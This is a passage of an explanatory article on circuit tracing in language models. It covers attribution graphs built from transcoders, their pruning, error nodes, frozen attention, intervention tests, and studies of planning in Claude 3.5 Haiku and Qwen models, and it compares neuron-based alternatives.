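where I is the identity matrix. The influence of a node is the sum of its entries in B for the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that carry 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For a prompt with an invented acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A looser threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

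Unlike the 2024 greedy search, this score also adds up the weak paths. But because it ignores signs, a node that promotes an answer by one path and suppresses it by another looks influential even if its effects cancel out. Pruning also affects how sparse a transcoder should be. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have five to ten times as many active features as the final graph is meant to keep.

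People then group the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. In the finished diagram, the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the correct letter in the correct position, and these feed features that promote "DAG".

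Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for all their cases. Features need grouping partly because a CLT feature is often narrower than the concept being studied. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. The groups depend on the analyst's judgement, and the final diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem". The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply only to the underlying graphs.

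### What came from earlier work

Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as "essentially the same" as in Dunefsky and colleagues' work. They also name *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) as a close predecessor. Both earlier teams used transcoders and stop-gradients to draw graphs of single prompts, and also studied connections that are the same on every prompt. Anthropic's team lists four changes: cross-layer features, more global pruning, error nodes and a better interface for exploring the graphs.

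Anthropic's pruning clearly differs from that of Ge and colleagues, who also worked backward from the output but removed each node, and every path through it, as soon as its contribution fell below a threshold. The error nodes are less of a departure, since Dunefsky and colleagues already had nodes for transcoder errors. Ge and colleagues recognised the errors as "uninterpretable leaf nodes" and removed them.

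Before either of these, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a model of 70 million parameters and gave each SAE's error its own node in the circuit. Removing the errors of the SAEs on the residual stream made the model's performance collapse. The errors evidently carried information that the features lacked, so a graph without them can look cleaner than the computation it describes.

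Ameisen and colleagues trace frozen attention to Anthropic's earlier work on small transformers that had only attention layers. That work split each attention head into a QK circuit, which uses vectors called queries and keys to determine where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head copies. When the attention pattern is held fixed, the copying is linear.

### Why single prompts became the focus

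Attribution graphs differ from the earlier transcoder work more in aim than in mathematics. Dunefsky and colleagues' "primary motivation" for transcoders was to find connections that hold on every input. Ameisen and colleagues share that long-term goal, but nearly all their results come from graphs of single prompts, which they concede are valid only locally.

Their reason is interference, in which features overlap by accident because they all use the same residual stream. A CLT with 10 million features has nearly 50 trillion pairs of features in different layers, so many pairs overlap this way. Their term for the fixed part of a connection, the dot product without the activation, is its virtual weight. For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights were on connections to features with no clear relation to games.

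To see how common this is, the researchers sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a substantial share linked features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text, but most of the evidence points to interference.

One remedy is to look only at features that matter for a narrow task. When the researchers kept just those active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, most connections made sense. The other remedy is to correct each virtual weight V for how often the two features are active together. The researchers call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

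TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source feature s, weighted toward tokens where the target feature t is strongly active. If V is 0.5 and this average is 2, TWERA is 1. If V is 5 but the features are never active together, TWERA is 0. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used a simpler average of the same kind.

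TWERA removed many unrelated connections from the list for the games feature, but it gives high scores to some pairs with tiny virtual weights only because they often appear together. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active at once, and even a strong negative connection scores close to zero. It covers only the direct route through the residual stream and leaves out attention.

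Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, so general circuits remain hard to read. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

### Where frozen attention hides the answer

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the "Sally" features at the name's first appearance to the "Sally" output. It doesn't show why the model attended to that name, which is the interesting part. Earlier research had found that some heads, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared.

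The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model selected the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases like these, their graphs are "essentially useless".

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) lists Marks, Dunefsky, Ge and Ameisen and their colleagues as all treating attention as a constant. This is true of Ge and colleagues' main graph, but they also had a second step for explaining attention. A head's attention score, before the model converts scores into weights, is a product of one vector from each position. Both vectors are linear in the residual stream, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

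score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i · W_QK d_j) + error terms

Feature i is at the position that attends, feature j is at the position it attends to, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for the attention head. In a text where "WebM" appears twice, GPT-2 predicts "M" after the second "Web". The largest contributions to the attention score came from pairs of "Web" features and features that mean "the previous token was Web". Anthropic's first graphs explained less about attention scores than Ge and colleagues' work from a year earlier.

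Anthropic added such a step in July 2025. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into feature pairs and measured how much each head contributed to each edge. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads tended to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the attention-score calculation, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the answer.

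The drawback of these explanations is that the number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But attributions through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders.

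The method also explains the scores better than it explains the final pattern. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other words scored low, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and they offer another way to split the scores. In May 2026 Anthropic released a tool for studying individual heads, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe in *HeadVis*.

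### Where errors and inactive features hide it

Error nodes can block a trace entirely. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled capitals, for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. The problem also occurs with less unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes for the important circuits to be traced. Even in the multiple-choice example, error nodes kept Kamath and colleagues from finding out how the "correct answer" features arise.

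Graphs also contain only active features. If a model gives an answer because one feature switched another off, the feature that was switched off has no node. Researchers can add it if they already suspect it matters, or compare the prompt with a similar one on which it is active, but neither option helps much in finding an unexpected mechanism.

### The recipe without cross-layer features

Most of this construction also works with PLTs, where each feature has one decoder vector, so the sum over layers in the edge formula reduces to a single term. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open library, developed partly at Anthropic, that accepts either kind of transcoder. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and users can draw graphs in a web browser without providing their own computing hardware. They can also change a feature's activation and see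 how the output changes.

A later version of *circuit-tracer*, described on its PyPI page, supports PLTs for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and CLTs for fewer models. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to prompts with images. They trained a PLT for each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B's language model, and kept the frozen attention, the edge formula and the error nodes.

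## What the graphs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and how well they match it

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They tested the graphs by changing features inside Haiku, and the results supported the main steps in their published examples. Broader tests on the 18-layer research model were less favourable. The replacement model and the original respond similarly to a change at first, but their responses diverge over later layers.

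### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

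To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features about the same. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

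If Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which "California" features were active. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed stronger activation, and all of these involved places that are not US states. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit.

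The Sacramento result is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the prompt mentions neither California nor any place in it. The result doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the shortcut.

### A rhyme planned at the line break

The second example is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that at the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

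The planned word also influenced the words before it. When Haiku wrote "like", the "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature they had found in a different poem. They tried this at each token, and it changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line didn't rhyme, but it made sense and led to the injected word, as one would expect if these features represent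 a target for the whole line.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan or the CLT lacked a feature for the planned word.

Anthropic's researchers published examples where their method had worked, which they call existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in these examples, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

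### How to test a graph on the original model

Changing a CLT feature in the original model is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature reads at layer 3. Its decoder vector for layer 5 may partly represent how the original layer-5 MLP responds to what layer 3 wrote. If researchers add all the feature's decoder vectors while the model runs normally, that MLP also responds, so the same effect is counted twice.

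Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They choose an end layer, say layer 5, and fix every MLP output up to that layer at its value from the normal run, changing only the feature's own contributions. From layer 6 onward, the MLP layers run as usual and can react. They keep the attention patterns fixed throughout, so these experiments can't reveal effects that depend on changing where the model attends.

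Constrained patching confirms some of a graph's predictions almost by construction. The graph computes a direct effect from one feature's decoder vectors and another's encoder vector. The experiment changes the residual stream by the same decoder vectors and measures the result with the same encoder vector. If the first feature supplies 1.6 of the second's total input of 1.8, switching the first off must leave the second with an input of about 0.2, even if the original MLP layers in between would have responded quite differently.

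The change tests the graph mainly after the end layer, where the original model's MLP layers process it. A step that the graph predicts may not exist there, or a mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, the answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features.

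The choice of end layer can also make the results look somewhat stronger. In the acronym study on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each group of features, the end layer that gave the strongest suppression of the correct answer.

### Why researchers push features below zero

In many of these experiments, the researchers reversed features instead of switching them off, for example by changing an activation of 3 to −3. Ameisen and colleagues connect this choice to the variance that the CLT leaves unexplained. One feature rarely captures everything the model represents about a concept, and the rest may be in other features or in the error nodes. Setting the feature to zero leaves the rest in place, while a negative value can cancel it.

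Pushing a feature strongly negative may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, because features never have negative activations in normal use. Large positive pushes carry the same risk. When Lindsey and colleagues tried to make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, the swap worked only when they set the "synonym" features to about four times their normal strength.

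Strong interventions can also have effects that the graph doesn't predict. To add 36 and 59, Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. If suppressing the features for the final 9 worked the same way, Haiku would add 6 and 6 to get the last digit and answer 92, but it answered 91.

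### Tests beyond the chosen examples

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model more systematically. Over 20 prompts, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with what happened to the second feature when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the pairs in the same order. Some of this correlation may come from direct effects that the procedure guarantees. The graphs were also better than activation strength or direct edges alone at predicting how removing a feature would affect the model's output, so the longer paths contain useful information.

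A more demanding test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare all the effects that follow. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the effects in the two models was about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two effects of equal size at that angle would give the same error, so their sizes probably still matched fairly well at that point.

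The differences then compound from layer to layer. The reactions diverge gradually in direction, but their sizes can become very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps using the old scale.

Larger CLTs reproduce the original model's outputs better but did slightly worse on this test, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. PLTs did about equally well, so the drift is not specific to features that write across layers.

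The case studies can succeed despite this drift because only a few strong effects have to go in the right direction. Suppose the graph predicts that suppressing "Dallas" will weaken the "Texas" features by 80%, but they weaken by only 40%. The case study still supports a link from Dallas to Texas, but a test of the whole model would record a large error. The researchers also changed groups of features at once, often by large amounts, on prompts where the method had already worked. A validated graph is therefore better evidence that one concept influences another than of how large the influence is.

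### The search for planning in open models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (April 2026) looked for similar planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study is not fully independent, since Ameisen was the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, but it examines different models and uses PLTs instead of a CLT.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for the future word (backward planning). Being able to predict the future word from the model's activations is not enough, because the model may not use that information.

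In the simplest task, the model has to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, "an" is correct if the model is going to output "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

The graphs contained features for "accountant" that promoted "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so it depends largely on intermediate features for saying "a" or "an". Constrained patching does not guarantee multi-step effects of this kind.

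Hanna and Ameisen tested couplets with 985 opening lines, which they generated with a larger Qwen model to avoid memorised poems. The 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, but unlike Haiku's, its graphs showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model attended back to the first line and retrieved the sound it needed, such as "-ayed". This is closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku.

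At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

To look for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines that the models had written with and without this intervention and removed the last word of each. They then had the models finish both versions while steering them toward the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so steering had not led them to write earlier words that set it up better. In a few couplets, though, the larger models seemed to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

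These results confirm that a feature for a future word can affect the word before it, but they do not reproduce the Haiku finding that a plan can shape a whole line. Planning increased with model size, so a more capable model such as Haiku may well plan further ahead. For now, the evidence for planning a whole line comes mainly from one closed model. The Dallas example has better outside support, since Hanna and Ameisen report that circuits for multi-step reasoning in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B look similar to Claude's.

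### Could researchers use neurons instead?

A graph built from the model's own neurons would not need a replacement for the MLP layers, which would remove one source of mismatch and avoid having to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025 by setting weakly active neurons to zero and treating the rest as features. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders both performed substantially better than these thresholded neurons, though the researchers thought neurons could still provide useful insights.

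Later work has been more favourable to neurons. Arora and colleagues found them as sparse as SAE features and built a complete circuit-tracing method on them. But transcoders are better than SAEs for circuit work, so matching SAEs is a weaker result than matching transcoders would be.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative has two clean poles. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata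 calls this a working hypothesis. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one counts weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November post on Anthropic's alignment blog, reached a similar view by studying what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, text that needs the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

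Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters for circuits because the main purpose of a CLT is to merge features that recur from layer to layer. If the finding holds widely, researchers might be able to group recurring neurons by their outputs without training a CLT. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering a model with neurons works about as well as using trained methods, so interventions may not need a transcoder either.

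However, a circuit graph could have clearly labeled neurons and still be too large to follow. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

A model also needs many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its loss by 2.9%. Haiku's CLT uses an average of 235 features per token across all layers combined. That comparison probably makes the CLT look better than it is, because the CLT leaves more than a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained.

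inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Neuron graphs may therefore become harder to read as models grow, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

Neurons in many current models, including Qwen and Llama, multiply two values read separately from the residual stream. Unlike the input to a transcoder feature, their activations don't split exactly into a sum of earlier contributions, so the edges of a neuron graph have to be approximate.

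A direct comparison would draw neuron and transcoder graphs for the same prompts and test both with the same interventions. Anthropic's interpretability team may not make this comparison. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.
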